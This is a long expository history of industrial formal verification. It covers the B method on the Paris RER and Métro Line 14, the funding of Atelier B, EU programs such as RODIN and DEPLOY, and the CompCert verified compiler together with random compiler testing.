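In the early 1980s, Line A of the RER, the regional express network, was the most crowded line in Paris. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, wanted to shorten the interval between trains from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 2 minutes. This would allow 30 trains an hour instead of 24 and save the cost of building another line. With trains so close together, a driver's mistake would be more dangerous, so a computer would compare each train's speed and position with a safety limit and apply the emergency brake if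 necessary. The system, SACEM, was the first on French railways in which software was critical to safety. A consortium led by GEC Alsthom (now Alstom) began serious work in 1982, and trains were running at two-minute intervals by May 1989, as Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston report in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993).

The idea of using proof came from the supplier. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom thought exhaustive testing was impossible, and around 1980 he found an alternative in Tony Hoare's work on preconditions and postconditions. Engineers wrote these conditions by hand for each procedure in the roughly 9,000 lines of critical code, then proved them. RATP initially worried that the engineers might have copied the code's behavior into the conditions, in which case the proofs would confirm any mistake. A team of ten, including people from RATP and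 SNCF, therefore wrote a new specification based on what the system was supposed to do and compared it with the conditions. The team used an early form of B, a method devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, the French computer scientist who had also started the Z notation.

*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, a set of slides by Bonvoisin, the head of RATP's safety and reliability division, reports that this work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before SACEM went into full service. Craigen and his colleagues, who interviewed the participants in 1992, recorded "fifteen to twenty differences". These are probably the same findings, but two specifications can differ without either being dangerous, so there may have been fewer real hazards. Bonvoisin's 2017 paper of the same title adds that testing had missed these errors and that RATP had seen no unsafe behavior from SACEM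 in 26 years of operation.

The formal work on SACEM took 120,000 hours, or more than 13 hours for each verified line. At the hours per person-year recorded for the NSA's LOCK system, that is about 64 person-years. The seL4 team later verified a similar amount of code with about a third of the labor, but it had a proof assistant, while SACEM's engineers worked mostly by hand. Dehbonei and Mejia of GEC Alsthom concluded in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) that no industrial use of B was conceivable without proper tools.

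### How RATP came to impose B

*New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) reports that GEC Alsthom, RATP and SNCF started a project in 1989 to develop B tools and train engineers. GEC Alsthom soon used B for an SNCF speed-control system of about 19,000 lines of code and for a smaller one on the Calcutta metro. It expected formal methods to help it sell abroad.

RATP was meanwhile planning Météor, the driverless Line 14. It had a recent warning from Lyon, where work on Line D had begun in 1979. Lecomte recalls in *The Big Picture* (2021) that the line's automatic pilot ran into budget and schedule trouble and was not complete until 1992. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which now sells the main B tool, but RATP had good reason to worry, because a driverless train has nobody in the cab to notice a software mistake.

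Matra Transport, GEC Alsthom's partner on SACEM and later part of Siemens, won the Line 14 contract. According to Bonvoisin, RATP began paying in 1993 to turn the B tools into an industrial product, Atelier B, and in 1995 required Matra to use B for the train protection software. Matra's engineers had been writing B models since 1993, so the requirement may have confirmed a choice they had already made. Either way, Matra could no longer drop the method under deadline pressure, which had led GEC Alsthom to give up part of the proof for SNCF's speed-control system.

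### From abstract machine to code

A developer using B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of data, operations that change the data, and an invariant that must always hold. Line 14's control system divides the track into blocks and gives each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass. In a much simpler version, two trains travel in the same direction along numbered blocks, and `limit` is the number of the last block the rear train may enter.

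```
data:       rear, limit, front   (block numbers)
invariant:  rear ≤ limit < front

front_moves:    front := front + 1
extend_limit:   limit := any number from limit to front − 1
rear_moves:     if rear < limit, then rear := rear + 1
```

The invariant implies that the trains are never in the same block, because `rear` is always less than `front`. The tool now generates proof obligations. The starting positions must satisfy the invariant, and each operation must preserve it:

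1. For `front_moves`, if limit < front, then limit < front + 1.
2. For `extend_limit`, the new limit is no lower than the old one, so it is at least `rear`, and it is at most front − 1, so it is less than `front`.
3. For `rear_moves`, if rear < limit, then rear + 1 ≤ limit, which is true because these are whole numbers.

If the developer forgets to check that rear < limit before moving the rear train, the last obligation becomes "if rear ≤ limit, then rear + 1 ≤ limit". This is false when rear equals limit, so the proof fails in a way that points to the missing check.

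The next step is refinement. The abstract machine leaves a choice open: if `limit` is 4 and `front` is 8, the new limit may be 4, 5, 6 or 7. It also assumes that the computer knows where the front train is. A real controller has only a table showing which blocks are occupied, so the developer replaces `front` with such a table and states how the two are related. The entry for block `front` is true, and the entries for all blocks between `limit` and `front` are false. The operation becomes a loop:

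```
extend_limit:
    while occupied[limit + 1] is false
        limit := limit + 1
```

The developer must now prove that the loop does something the abstract machine allowed. At the start, `limit` is less than `front`. The loop adds 1 to `limit` only if the next block is empty, and `front` is not empty, so `limit` stays below `front`. Every pass brings `limit` closer to `front`, so the loop must end, and it ends when the next block is `front`. The new limit is then `front − 1`, or 7 in the example, which the abstract machine permits. The developer must also make `front_moves` update the table and prove that the update is correct.

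Developers keep refining the model until it uses only constructs that a tool can translate directly into a programming language, which was Ada on Line 14. Dehbonei and Mejia write that this excludes pointers, memory that the program requests while running, and numbers with decimal fractions. They also applied B only to programs that do one thing at a time. These limits suit train protection, where the computer repeatedly reads its inputs and updates its outputs. The limits also exclude much of what made seL4 hard to verify.

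### Proof obligations per month

Line 14's B model generated about 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), 8.1 percent of the proofs needed human help, which took 7.1 person-months. That is about 2,250 obligations, or around 15 per person per working day.

RATP's slides give a much larger figure for the Ada code generated from B, 150,000 lines. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000), an account of the operator's own checks, resolves the conflict by giving the same figure for the generated code and its data together. The data describe the track and the trains, and developers kept them separate so that the same code could run on different equipment. If the code has 86,000 lines, the data account for the other 64,000.

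Siemens used B again for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, a project that ended in 2006.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing human proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months of human proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Human proofs per person-month | 317 | 313 |

People spent less time on proofs at Roissy because the tools left them fewer obligations to prove, though they proved them no faster than on Line 14. If people had needed to prove 8.1 percent of the obligations, as on Line 14, the work would have taken more than 11 person-months. Siemens had also automated most of the refinement. Its tools generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines in the B model, but this automation made the code about 10 percent less efficient, according to Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial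 Project* (2021).

The share of proofs reported as automatic depends partly on how they are counted. At Roissy, people wrote 61 general-purpose demonstrations that proved 2,000 obligations, and Siemens counted all 2,000 as automatic. A similar difference in counting may explain why Leuschel says that only 83 percent of Line 14's proofs were automatic, while Mentré's figures work out to 92 percent.

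These person-months also exclude most of the work. All proof activity took about 27 percent of the labor at Roissy, and analyzing the specification documents and asking questions about them took another 18 percent. Siemens later supplied train control for New York's Canarsie Line, where engineers spent 28 person-months writing the requirements in B and 9 each on refinement, interactive proof and functional testing. A buyer of verified software therefore pays mainly for people who can turn railway rules into precise statements.

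### Whether Line 14 had no bugs

Lecomte says that by 2010 nobody had found a bug in the 86,000 lines of Line 14 software, which was still at version 1.0. Leuschel repeated the claim in 2021.

Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP supplemented the proofs with its own checks. Its team built 23 models of the system's functions with a different method, ran more than 5,000 tests on simulated equipment, made 400 criticisms of the specifications, and reported 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. The supplier corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the latest version.

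Both accounts can be true. RATP's team worked alongside the developers, so it may have found many of the anomalies before the proofs were complete. Other anomalies may have come from the specification, from the data or from software that Matra wrote without B. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many were in proved code. The claim that Line 14 had no bugs is therefore best read to mean only that, once the proofs were complete, nobody found a place where the generated code departed from its specification.

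Checking the data was a separate job from checking the code, because a train given the wrong length for a block can pass its target even if every line of code is correct. RATP's team worked backward from the data that Matra's tools had produced to the original description of the line and compared the results, which revealed a great many errors.

Lecomte himself warns against trusting proof too much. He describes another automatic pilot whose software was entirely proved but which could not stop a train precisely at the station, because its specification was wrong. He credits Line 14's success to the effort engineers put into designing the whole system.

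The prover could also be wrong. Atelier B has no small trusted core like Isabelle's. It relies on a database of more than 2,700 mathematical rules, and one false rule could let it prove something untrue. In an article for BCS-FACS's *FACS FACTS Issue 2026-1* (2026), Lecomte describes how the developers prepared the prover for RATP's approval. In 1995 they checked 1,535 of the rules with a separate prover that Abrial had written and found that 59 were false. They corrected 55 and removed the other four. For rules that Abrial's prover could not handle, engineers wrote proofs by hand, and a panel of about ten people from five companies reviewed them. Users and developers have found a few tens of faulty rules since 1998, often because the tool had accepted an incorrect model. According to Lecomte, none of these errors led to a false proof about safety.

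### Who paid for Atelier B

The five-year program that turned GEC Alsthom's prototype into Atelier B cost €3 million. Lecomte lists its backers as RATP, SNCF and INRETS, a public institute for transport research. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, also credits "major investments" by these three. The software company Steria did the development, and the developers tuned the prover on realistic proofs from Matra's models. *Atelier B, from Steria to Clearsy* (2025) dates the first release to 1994 and the industrial version to 1998, the year Line 14 opened.

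The €3 million was a small sum for a tool that manufacturers still use. DARPA spent more than 30 times as much on HACMS. The €3 million excludes Matra's modeling and proof work, which RATP presumably paid for in the price of the line.

ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* states that Atelier B would not exist without RATP. ClearSy has a reason to flatter an important customer, but the claim is plausible. GEC Alsthom already had tools for its own projects and little reason to give its competitor Matra the same advantage, while RATP bought from both companies and wanted both to be able to use B. However, Craigen and his colleagues report that GEC Alsthom planned to sell its tools eventually. Without the public money, B would probably have survived inside one manufacturer, but Matra might not have had a usable tool in time for Line 14.

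RATP had more to gain from verification than most of its funders. It runs its signaling equipment for decades, and if an error appears in the twentieth year, it has to restrict service and pay for new safety checks. It also owns many lines, so it could reuse the same tool. RATP received a large part of B's benefits on its own tracks, whereas CSIRO struggled to show that seL4's benefits stayed in Australia. Long ownership probably mattered more than public ownership, since a private company with a 30-year metro concession would have had much the same incentive.

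### Line 1 and the export market

RATP kept using B after Line 14. Bonvoisin lists B software for train equipment in 2010, for another driverless system in 2011 and for trackside equipment in 2013. Line 1, the oldest in the Métro, began running without drivers in 2011. Its suppliers used B in a new way, to check the line's data automatically. Engineers write each rule about the track as a B formula, and a tool tests whether the thousands of values in the database satisfy it.

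Exports are the best evidence that the method could pay for itself. Lecomte lists lines in New York, Hong Kong, Delhi, Singapore, São Paulo and Barcelona among those that use software developed with B. Leuschel reports that Alstom's Urbalis 400, a train-control product that relies on B, runs on more than 100 metro lines and has about a quarter of the world market for systems in which trains report their positions by radio. ClearSy estimates that about 30 percent of all such systems use B. If both figures count the market in the same way, Urbalis 400 accounts for most of B's share of it.

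These companies had reasons to use B beyond RATP's instructions. Slides from Atelier B (2001) report that Matra used it on all its projects, even for parts that didn't affect safety, and that B software cost about as much as conventional software but was of higher quality. Two Siemens engineers quoted by Leuschel said B was cheaper over the whole development process. Suppliers have an interest in saying so, but Siemens and Alstom also kept paying for the work. They could reuse their models from one metro to the next and skip the tests of individual procedures, which the proofs had made unnecessary.

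Public bodies helped start the B method's use from 1989 to 1998, and two manufacturers then took it to dozens of cities. This counts against the claim that markets rarely sustain verification. Many of the manufacturers' customers were public transport authorities, so public money still paid for much of the result, but it was spent on buying metro systems rather than subsidizing research.

### PERF and suppliers who do not use B

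RATP could not impose B everywhere. In 2001 it began replacing its interlockings, the equipment that stops signalers from setting conflicting routes. It tried to model the interlocking rules in B but gave up. Signaling engineers found the language too different from their own, and no supplier built computerized interlockings with B. RATP accepted a design based on Petri nets, a graphical notation for systems with many simultaneous events, and had specialists prove its safety with a model checker.

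After that experience, RATP adopted a different policy. Since 2010 it has used PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"), in which the customer does the proving. The supplier can write its software in C, Ada or the graphical language SCADE. RATP translates the finished program into a formal model, adds the safety requirements and its assumptions about trains and track, and uses a tool to search for violations of the requirements.

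The tool uses k-induction. In its simplest form, this means proving that a property holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. The proof often fails even when the property is true, because the tool can find a safe state that leads to an unsafe one but that the program can never reach. The tool then assumes that the property has held for several cycles in a row, say five, and tries to prove it for the sixth. This rules out many of the unreachable states, because no sequence of five safe cycles leads to them. The tool must also check the first five cycles directly.

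PERF gives RATP evidence that does not depend on the supplier's tests or proofs. If a program changes, engineers can rerun the proofs almost automatically. Bonvoisin says the approach has revealed unsafe scenarios nobody expected, but gives no figures for their number or for cost. PERF proves less than B does, since it covers only the safety properties that RATP chooses to state, and it finds errors only after the supplier has written the code. But RATP can apply it to any supplier's product, which keeps more companies in the bidding.

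RATP's Octys system combines train-control equipment from competing manufacturers, which must work together safely. Some of the safety rules for the combined system rested only on expert review, because the manufacturers would not share their reasoning with one another. RATP worried that a future supplier might misread these rules, so it asked ClearSy and Siemens to model the whole system in Event-B, a later form of the B method that European research projects helped to develop.

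### What EN 50128 adds

EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, ranks software by how much safety depends on it, up to safety integrity level 4, which covers functions such as preventing collisions. The standard classes formal methods as "Highly Recommended" for levels 3 and 4. A supplier may use other techniques but must justify the choice.

French approval rules encourage the use of B less strongly than RATP's order to Matra did, but more widely. Since 2002, they have required an independent assessor to check new urban rail systems against the standards and the state of the art. A supplier needs approval before its system can carry passengers. If it uses B, it can submit its proofs as evidence, which the assessor already knows how to judge, and so avoid some of the other work of getting approval. The makers of A1-rated computers never had this advantage, because few customers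 wanted the rating their proofs earned.

EN 50128 alone does not explain B's success, because its recommendation applies to every supplier in Europe and most train-control systems still do not use B. RATP went further than the standard by making it policy to request formal methods in its calls for tender and by doing its own safety checks in addition to the independent assessor's. CENELEC, which publishes the standard, issued a successor, EN 50716, in 2023.

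### B in 2026

The initial public program paid for only a small part of today's Atelier B, which ClearSy maintains. ClearSy's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) puts the total development effort at more than 100 person-years and mentions support from 24 collaborative research projects. If the program's €3 million had paid for all of that work, a person-year would have cost at most €30,000.

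The long life of metro lines also limits how much Atelier B can change. Lecomte explains that even small changes to how the tool words, names or orders its proof obligations could force customers to redo proofs finished years ago. ClearSy has therefore kept this part unchanged since the first industrial project, along with file formats from the 1990s and an in-house programming language that puts off new engineers. Whereas seL4's maintainers change the kernel and then have to repair its proofs, Atelier B's maintainers spare their customers much of that work by leaving old parts of the tool alone.

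## European research programs from ESPRIT to Shift2Rail

As a railway operator, RATP could require its suppliers to use the B method. The European Union instead funded formal methods through research consortia, hoping that the member companies would continue the work after the funding ended.

The EU funds this research through framework programs, which set its research priorities for several years at a time. The European Commission publishes calls for proposals, groups from several countries compete, and the winners typically get about three years of support. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, each grant's funding scheme sets the share of costs that the EU will repay. Companies often pay half of their own costs.

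Around 1980, the Commission wanted a European compiler for Ada, the Pentagon's new programming language, and a French-German consortium was in line for the contract. Bjørner, Gram and colleagues (2011), in *Dansk Datamatik Center*, recall that a small Danish institute of that name (DDC) put together a rival bid with two computer companies shortly before the deadline. The Danish bid won, the Commission paid half the cost, and the US Defense Department approved the resulting compiler before the French-German one. DDC had refined the compiler from a formal specification but had not proved it correct.

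### RAISE and ProCoS

ESPRIT, the European information technology program of the 1980s and 1990s, paid DDC and three industrial partners to develop a more general method, called RAISE. They produced a specification language, a way of refining specifications into code, and tools that generated proof obligations and proved the easy ones. Two of the partners, ICL and the Danish branch of ABB, used the tools. But according to the CORDIS description of the follow-up project, LaCoS, industry "still needs evidence" that formal methods work in large applications.

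By then DDC was closing. Some of its member companies had lost interest, and its founders admit they failed to convince major Danish companies of the benefits of formal methods. RAISE and its staff moved to a Danish software company, CRI, which marketed the method with some success. After EU funding ended in 1995, a United Nations University institute in Macau wrote new tools between 1998 and 2008, according to the project history on the RAISE website. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark later extended them.

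ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems") was basic research. An American company had proved a chain of translations correct from a programming language down to hardware, but had relied on an unverified prover. Tony Hoare and Dines Bjørner wanted a more complete foundation, with proofs from requirements down to circuits. The second ProCoS project ended with a prototype compiler that was only "partially proved correct", according to CORDIS.

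Its theories lasted longer, and in *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects*, Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) name two that still have research communities. One is the Duration Calculus, a logic for stating how long a system may spend in a given state. Hoare, Zhou Chaochen and Anders Ravn conceived it at a whiteboard in a Danish hotel, in the hour after a colleague's talk on electrical switching. A consortium pays for a lot of travel and meetings, and this meeting seems to have been worth the expense. The people dispersed, though, and Bjørner writes that his old institute no longer has an identifiable core of colleagues who work as they did in the 1990s.

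### From MATISSE to the Rodin platform

The next series of grants began with the B method. The MATISSE project tried B on a smartcard, a railway signaling system and a diagnostic system for doctors. RODIN then built an open-source tool platform, also called Rodin, for Event-B, the later form of B. DEPLOY paid companies to try Event-B and the platform on their own products.

| Project | Dates | Partners |
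|---|---|---|
| RAISE | 1985–1990 | DDC, ABB (Denmark), ICL, STL |
| LaCoS | 1990–1995 | CRI and others |
| ProCoS | May 1989–February 1992 | Technical University of Denmark, Kiel, Oxford, Royal Holloway, Aarhus, Manchester |
| ProCoS II | 1992–1995 | Oxford, Oldenburg, Kiel, Technical University of Denmark |
| MATISSE | April 2000–October 2002 | QinetiQ, ClearSy, Gemplus, Siemens, CNRS, Åbo Akademi, Southampton |
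| RODIN | September 2004–August 2007 | Newcastle, Åbo Akademi, ClearSy, Nokia, Praxis, ETH Zurich, Southampton, VT Engine Controls |
| DEPLOY | February 2008–April 2012 | Newcastle, Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Space Systems Finland and nine others |

DEPLOY cost €18 million (CORDIS, *Academia and industry join forces to make technology more resilient*), of which the EU contributed €12.4 million (CORDIS, *Keep it simple*). CORDIS has no figure for RODIN and lists the EU contribution as "No data".

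B describes a program, while Event-B describes a whole system, including the machine that the program controls and the people who use it. In place of B's operations, a model has events that may happen whenever their conditions are true. One of Bosch's trials in DEPLOY was a start/stop system, which turns a car's engine off at a red light to save fuel. A much simplified model might look like this:

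```
invariant:     if engine = off, then clutch = released

stop_engine:   when gear = neutral and clutch = released
               then engine := off
press_clutch:  clutch := pressed, engine := on
```

As in B, each event must preserve the invariant. `stop_engine` preserves it because it can happen only when the clutch is released, and `press_clutch` preserves it because it turns the engine on in the same step.

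In a real car, the driver moves the pedal before the computer reads the sensor. In Event-B, the developer can add this detail in a refinement. A new variable, `pedal`, records the pedal's true position, a new event changes it, and `press_clutch` now requires that `pedal` be pressed. In the Rodin handbook from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Michael Butler of Southampton describes this freedom to introduce new observable behavior during refinement as an essential difference from B. This freedom lets developers leave complicated interactions out of the first model and add them gradually.

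The refined model allows the engine to stay off for a moment after the driver presses the pedal. But plain Event-B cannot express a limit on this delay, which is a serious gap for a carmaker.

### What four companies did with Event-B

Romanovsky and Jones (2012), in *Final Assessment and Integration Results*, collected the companies' own assessments. DEPLOY had promised that by the end of the project each company would use formal methods in real product development and no longer need outside help. The original plan in CORDIS included a fifth sector, telecoms, but the final assessment covers only four.

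Bosch's engineers first modeled a cruise control in Event-B, which took about 120 days because the written requirements were far from formal. For a start/stop system, they described the system as state machines before writing the Event-B model, and the model took 45 days. The extra step helped, but the engineers also had more practice by then and were modeling a different system.

The proofs were easier than Bosch had expected. The start/stop model produced 4,215 proof obligations, and people had to prove 425 of them, about the same share as on Line 14 of the Paris Métro. Of those 425, 400 took less than a minute each, and only 13 took more than an hour.

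Bosch found that Event-B lacked timing and offered no practical way to model continuous control, such as the constant small adjustments that hold a car at a set speed. Rodin crashed several times, slowed down on a system that Bosch considered small, and did not properly support several engineers working on one model. Bosch called the method promising but said these problems had to be solved before full deployment. Drawing on the Bosch pilots, *Lessons from DEPLOYment* (Mazzara, Jones and Iliasov, 2016) argues against forcing a single formal language onto every stage from requirements to code.

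Siemens had used B for more than 15 years and wanted to extend proof from train software to whole train-control systems. Its engineers soon saw that a safety proof is pointless if the model assumes that nothing breaks. Once they added failures to the model, they could no longer prove some safety properties, because the real claim was only that an accident was very unlikely. They found a way to add probabilities to a single model, but it did not work across refinement steps. Siemens' system engineers also had little interest in learning a formal method. The company finished its prototypes and defined a process for future use.

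DEPLOY's success came from ProB, a University of Düsseldorf tool that the project's researchers improved and Siemens used to check each metro line's track data against more than a thousand rules. Atelier B had difficulty proving these rules over such large tables, while ProB evaluates each rule directly and shows where the data violate it.

In 2008 Siemens sent the Düsseldorf team the models for a line in San Juan without mentioning that they contained errors. ProB found four, and the team at first suspected a bug in its own tool. Siemens had already found the same four by hand, which took about a month of labor. ProB's main check took 17 minutes. On routine projects, checking time fell from two or three days to two or three hours, and Siemens needed B experts only when something failed. By 2012 it was using ProB on all its current projects, including Line 1 in Paris, though its customers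 still required it to run Atelier B too.

*Keep it simple* credits Event-B with software running in the Paris and Barcelona metros, but according to the final assessment, Event-B was used only in prototypes, and the working lines benefited from using ProB to check data in ordinary B. DEPLOY's best industrial result therefore came from ordinary B, the older method, in a company that already knew it.

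Space Systems Finland, a small software company, modeled part of the software for two instruments on BepiColombo, Europe's first mission to Mercury. The modeling exposed ambiguous requirements, which their authors changed, although the company could not tell whether a careful reading would have exposed them too. Most requirements described what the software should do in a given situation, which left few invariants to prove. For a later protocol that keeps several onboard computers in the same mode, ProB could check a model with two computers but ran out of memory with three. Almost a third of the company's staff tried the tools, but in 2012 the company had no commercial project that used them. The staff could not show that the benefit would justify the effort of learning them.

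SAP, which makes business software, decided at the outset to hide Event-B from its developers. The developers drew business processes in a familiar notation, and software translated the drawings into Event-B and used ProB to generate tests. Seven development teams tried this for two months after a two-hour workshop, and SAP then planned to introduce it across a whole product area. SAP's researchers wrote in the project newsletter that developers accepted test generation more readily than formal verification, because verification still needed too much manual work. The researchers were also still maintaining the system themselves and did not know whether ordinary developers could take over.

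Siemens and SAP each kept something from DEPLOY, but neither continued doing proofs in Event-B. The program that produced Atelier B cost a sixth as much as DEPLOY and had more lasting results, but it was supported by a contract with RATP, while the companies in DEPLOY could stop at any time.

### People who stayed and tools that needed an owner

This group of researchers stayed together through a series of short grants. Southampton, Åbo Akademi and ClearSy took part in MATISSE, RODIN and DEPLOY, despite gaps of 22 months before RODIN and about five months before DEPLOY. Alexander Romanovsky of Newcastle coordinated both RODIN and DEPLOY. Another EU project, ADVANCE, supported the Rodin platform from 2011 to 2014, according to the website *Event-B and the Rodin Platform*. The Rodin Workshop (2013) lists Romanovsky, Butler and colleagues from ClearSy, Düsseldorf and Åbo among the organizers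 of a users' meeting in Toulouse in June 2013. Together the grants provided more than a decade of funding, but the group had to win a new one every few years.

Each new bid also needed a new purpose, which may have affected the software. Universities in DEPLOY wrote many extensions for Rodin, some at the companies' request. Bosch found the platform itself mature but much less stable once several extensions were running. SAP found that ProB could not check a model that another extension had divided into modules, and that nobody had a procedure for making extensions work together. Each consortium member can deliver an extension and report it as a result, but making them all work together is duller work that continues after the final report.

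Lecomte (2012) announced that a new not-for-profit company, Rodin Tools, would take responsibility for the platform when DEPLOY ended, and called Rodin "ready to survive". Like the seL4 Foundation, the company had to look after software that anyone could use for free. But Rodin had the support of Systerel, a French company that uses Event-B in its railway work and that the handbook's acknowledgements call "the main driver behind the tool".

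### Shift2Rail

The EU changed its approach to railways in 2014, when it set up Shift2Rail, a partnership with manufacturers and the public bodies that own the tracks. The EU promised up to €450 million and the industry at least €470 million. The partnership could plan several rounds of projects in advance, and some of the members paying for the research would later buy the equipment.

Several Shift2Rail projects dealt with formal methods for signaling. In ASTRail, which ran from 2017 to 2019, researchers reviewed 114 publications and eight earlier projects and questioned 44 practitioners. They shortlisted 14 suitable methods but found that the railways had not settled on any one. After three decades of European funding, signaling companies new to formal methods still had little guidance on which to choose.

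X2Rail-2, a project run by Shift2Rail's own members, combined work on formal methods and on standard interfaces between signaling products. 4SECURail, which ran from 2019 to 2021, took the position of a track owner who buys from competing suppliers. It modeled the handover of a train from one radio control center to the next. The handover rules are written in ordinary language, so two suppliers can read them differently and build centers that do not work together. The project also examined costs and benefits for the track owner, but it had to estimate the savings because it used a demonstration instead of real equipment. Owners have the most to gain from a precise standard, because they pay for delays caused by incompatible products and can switch suppliers more easily when products are compatible.

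Europe's Rail replaced Shift2Rail in late 2021, with up to €600 million from the EU and a mandate until the end of 2031. The mandate is longer than MATISSE, RODIN and DEPLOY combined, but the program's individual projects still end after a few years, and any tools they produce will then need an owner.

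## CompCert, Frama-C and Astrée: tools from French public institutes

Several French public bodies give researchers permanent jobs, so the same people can maintain a tool after a grant ends. Inria is the national institute for computer science, and the CEA, the atomic energy commission, has a large software laboratory. The CNRS, the national research organization, supports a computing laboratory at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Their researchers still compete for grants, but mostly to pay for extra people and equipment.

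Inria's longest commitment of this kind is to the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began it there in 1984, and Inria has distributed it since 1989. Coq had been available for about 15 years when Xavier Leroy, another Inria researcher, started using it to build CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness.

### What it means to preserve a program's behavior

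A compiler translates a program into processor instructions. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the original program may not hold for the program that runs. The seL4 team dealt with this by checking the machine code of one kernel. Leroy wanted to prove the compiler itself correct, so that the result would cover every program compiled with it.

Blazy (2025), in *Verified compilation*, introduces the idea with a toy compiler that masters students now verify as an exercise. The source language has only sums, and the target machine keeps a stack of numbers. The compiler turns the expression x + 3 into three instructions:

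```
load x     (put the value of x on the stack)
push 3     (put 3 on the stack)
add        (replace the top two numbers with their sum)
```

If x is 6, the stack holds 6, then 6 and 3, then 9. The theorem is that for every expression and all values of the variables, the compiled code starts with an empty stack and ends with only the expression's value on it.

To prove this, it helps to prove the slightly stronger claim that the code for an expression puts the expression's value on top of whatever stack it starts with and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged.

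1. For a constant or a variable, the code is a single instruction that does just that.
2. For a sum a + b, the code consists of the code for a, the code for b and then `add`. Assume that the statement is true of a and b, which are shorter expressions. The code for a then puts a's value on the stack, and the code for b puts b's value above it.
3. `add` replaces these two numbers with their sum, which is the value of a + b.
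4. Every expression consists of constants and variables joined by a finite number of additions, so the statement is true of them all. With an empty starting stack, it gives the theorem.

The original theorem is too weak for step 2, because the code for b never starts with an empty stack.

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines a program's behavior as whether it stops or runs forever, together with all its inputs and outputs. A program can also "go wrong" by doing something that has no defined meaning in C, such as reading the third element of a two-element array. CompCert's theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program into a machine program, and the source program has a given behavior without going wrong, then the machine program has that behavior too.

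The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong. It also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it. Ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people need. But if someone has proved that a C program meets its specification, the theorem implies that the compiled machine code meets it too, with no further proof needed.

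### Three person-years of proof

CompCert translated C in 14 small steps in 2009 and in 18 by 2025. Leroy and his colleagues proved each step correct separately and then combined the proofs.

One difficult step in compilation is assigning a program's temporary values to registers, the fast storage slots where a processor does arithmetic. A program may use hundreds of these values, while a processor has only a few registers, and two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. Finding a good assignment is like coloring a map with few colors so that no neighbors match, and the best-known methods are hard to verify. To reduce what had to be proved, Leroy left the program that finds the assignment unproved and verified a simple checker that looks for clashes. If the checker finds one, compilation stops.

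The 2009 version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14 percent of those lines are the compiler and 76 percent are the correctness proof, or five to six lines of proof for each line of compiler. The seL4 proof needed about 23 lines for each line of C. One reason for the difference is that Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language, so he could prove properties of it directly in Coq, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code written for speed. At the labor rates implied by seL4's published costs, three person-years would cost $0.4 million to $0.8 million, excluding the two decades of work Inria had already put into Coq.

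On a small set of test programs, CompCert's output ran more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, and 12 percent slower than GCC's output at a common optimization setting. The gain over unoptimized code matters to aircraft makers, who often turned optimizations off and reviewed the machine code by hand because they did not trust their compilers.

Leroy listed what users still had to trust: the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, Coq and the tools that turned the Coq program into a running one, and the unverified parts of the compiler. Those parts included the parser, which reads the C text, and the assembler, which produces the binary code.

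### Testing compilers with random programs

Two years later a team at the University of Utah tested this list, along with ten other compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

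The hard part was generating test programs with only one correct result. The C standard of the time lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several results. If a test program contained any of these, two compilers could produce different results without either having a bug. Csmith therefore analyzes each program while generating it, discards unsafe fragments and adds run-time checks.

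In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown errors, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used free compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC errors the highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert has compiled some programs incorrectly. One of them tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but CompCert's compiled code gave false, apparently because it treated −1 as a very large positive number. This error and five similar ones were in the unverified code that prepares C programs for the verified steps. Two more errors came from the formal definition of the processor's instructions, which put no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The assembler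 rejected the resulting code, so it never ran.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, although they found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested. After Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the early steps, they tested the development version for six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so there are fewer places where errors can occur. That can't fully explain its better results, because Csmith found 4 errors in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimizations off. Csmith also had limits. For example, it generated no programs with decimal fractions, so it did not test how CompCert handles them. Even so, the results are some of the best evidence that a proof improves ordinary software, because people with no stake in CompCert applied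 the same test to verified and unverified compilers, a comparison that HACMS lacked.

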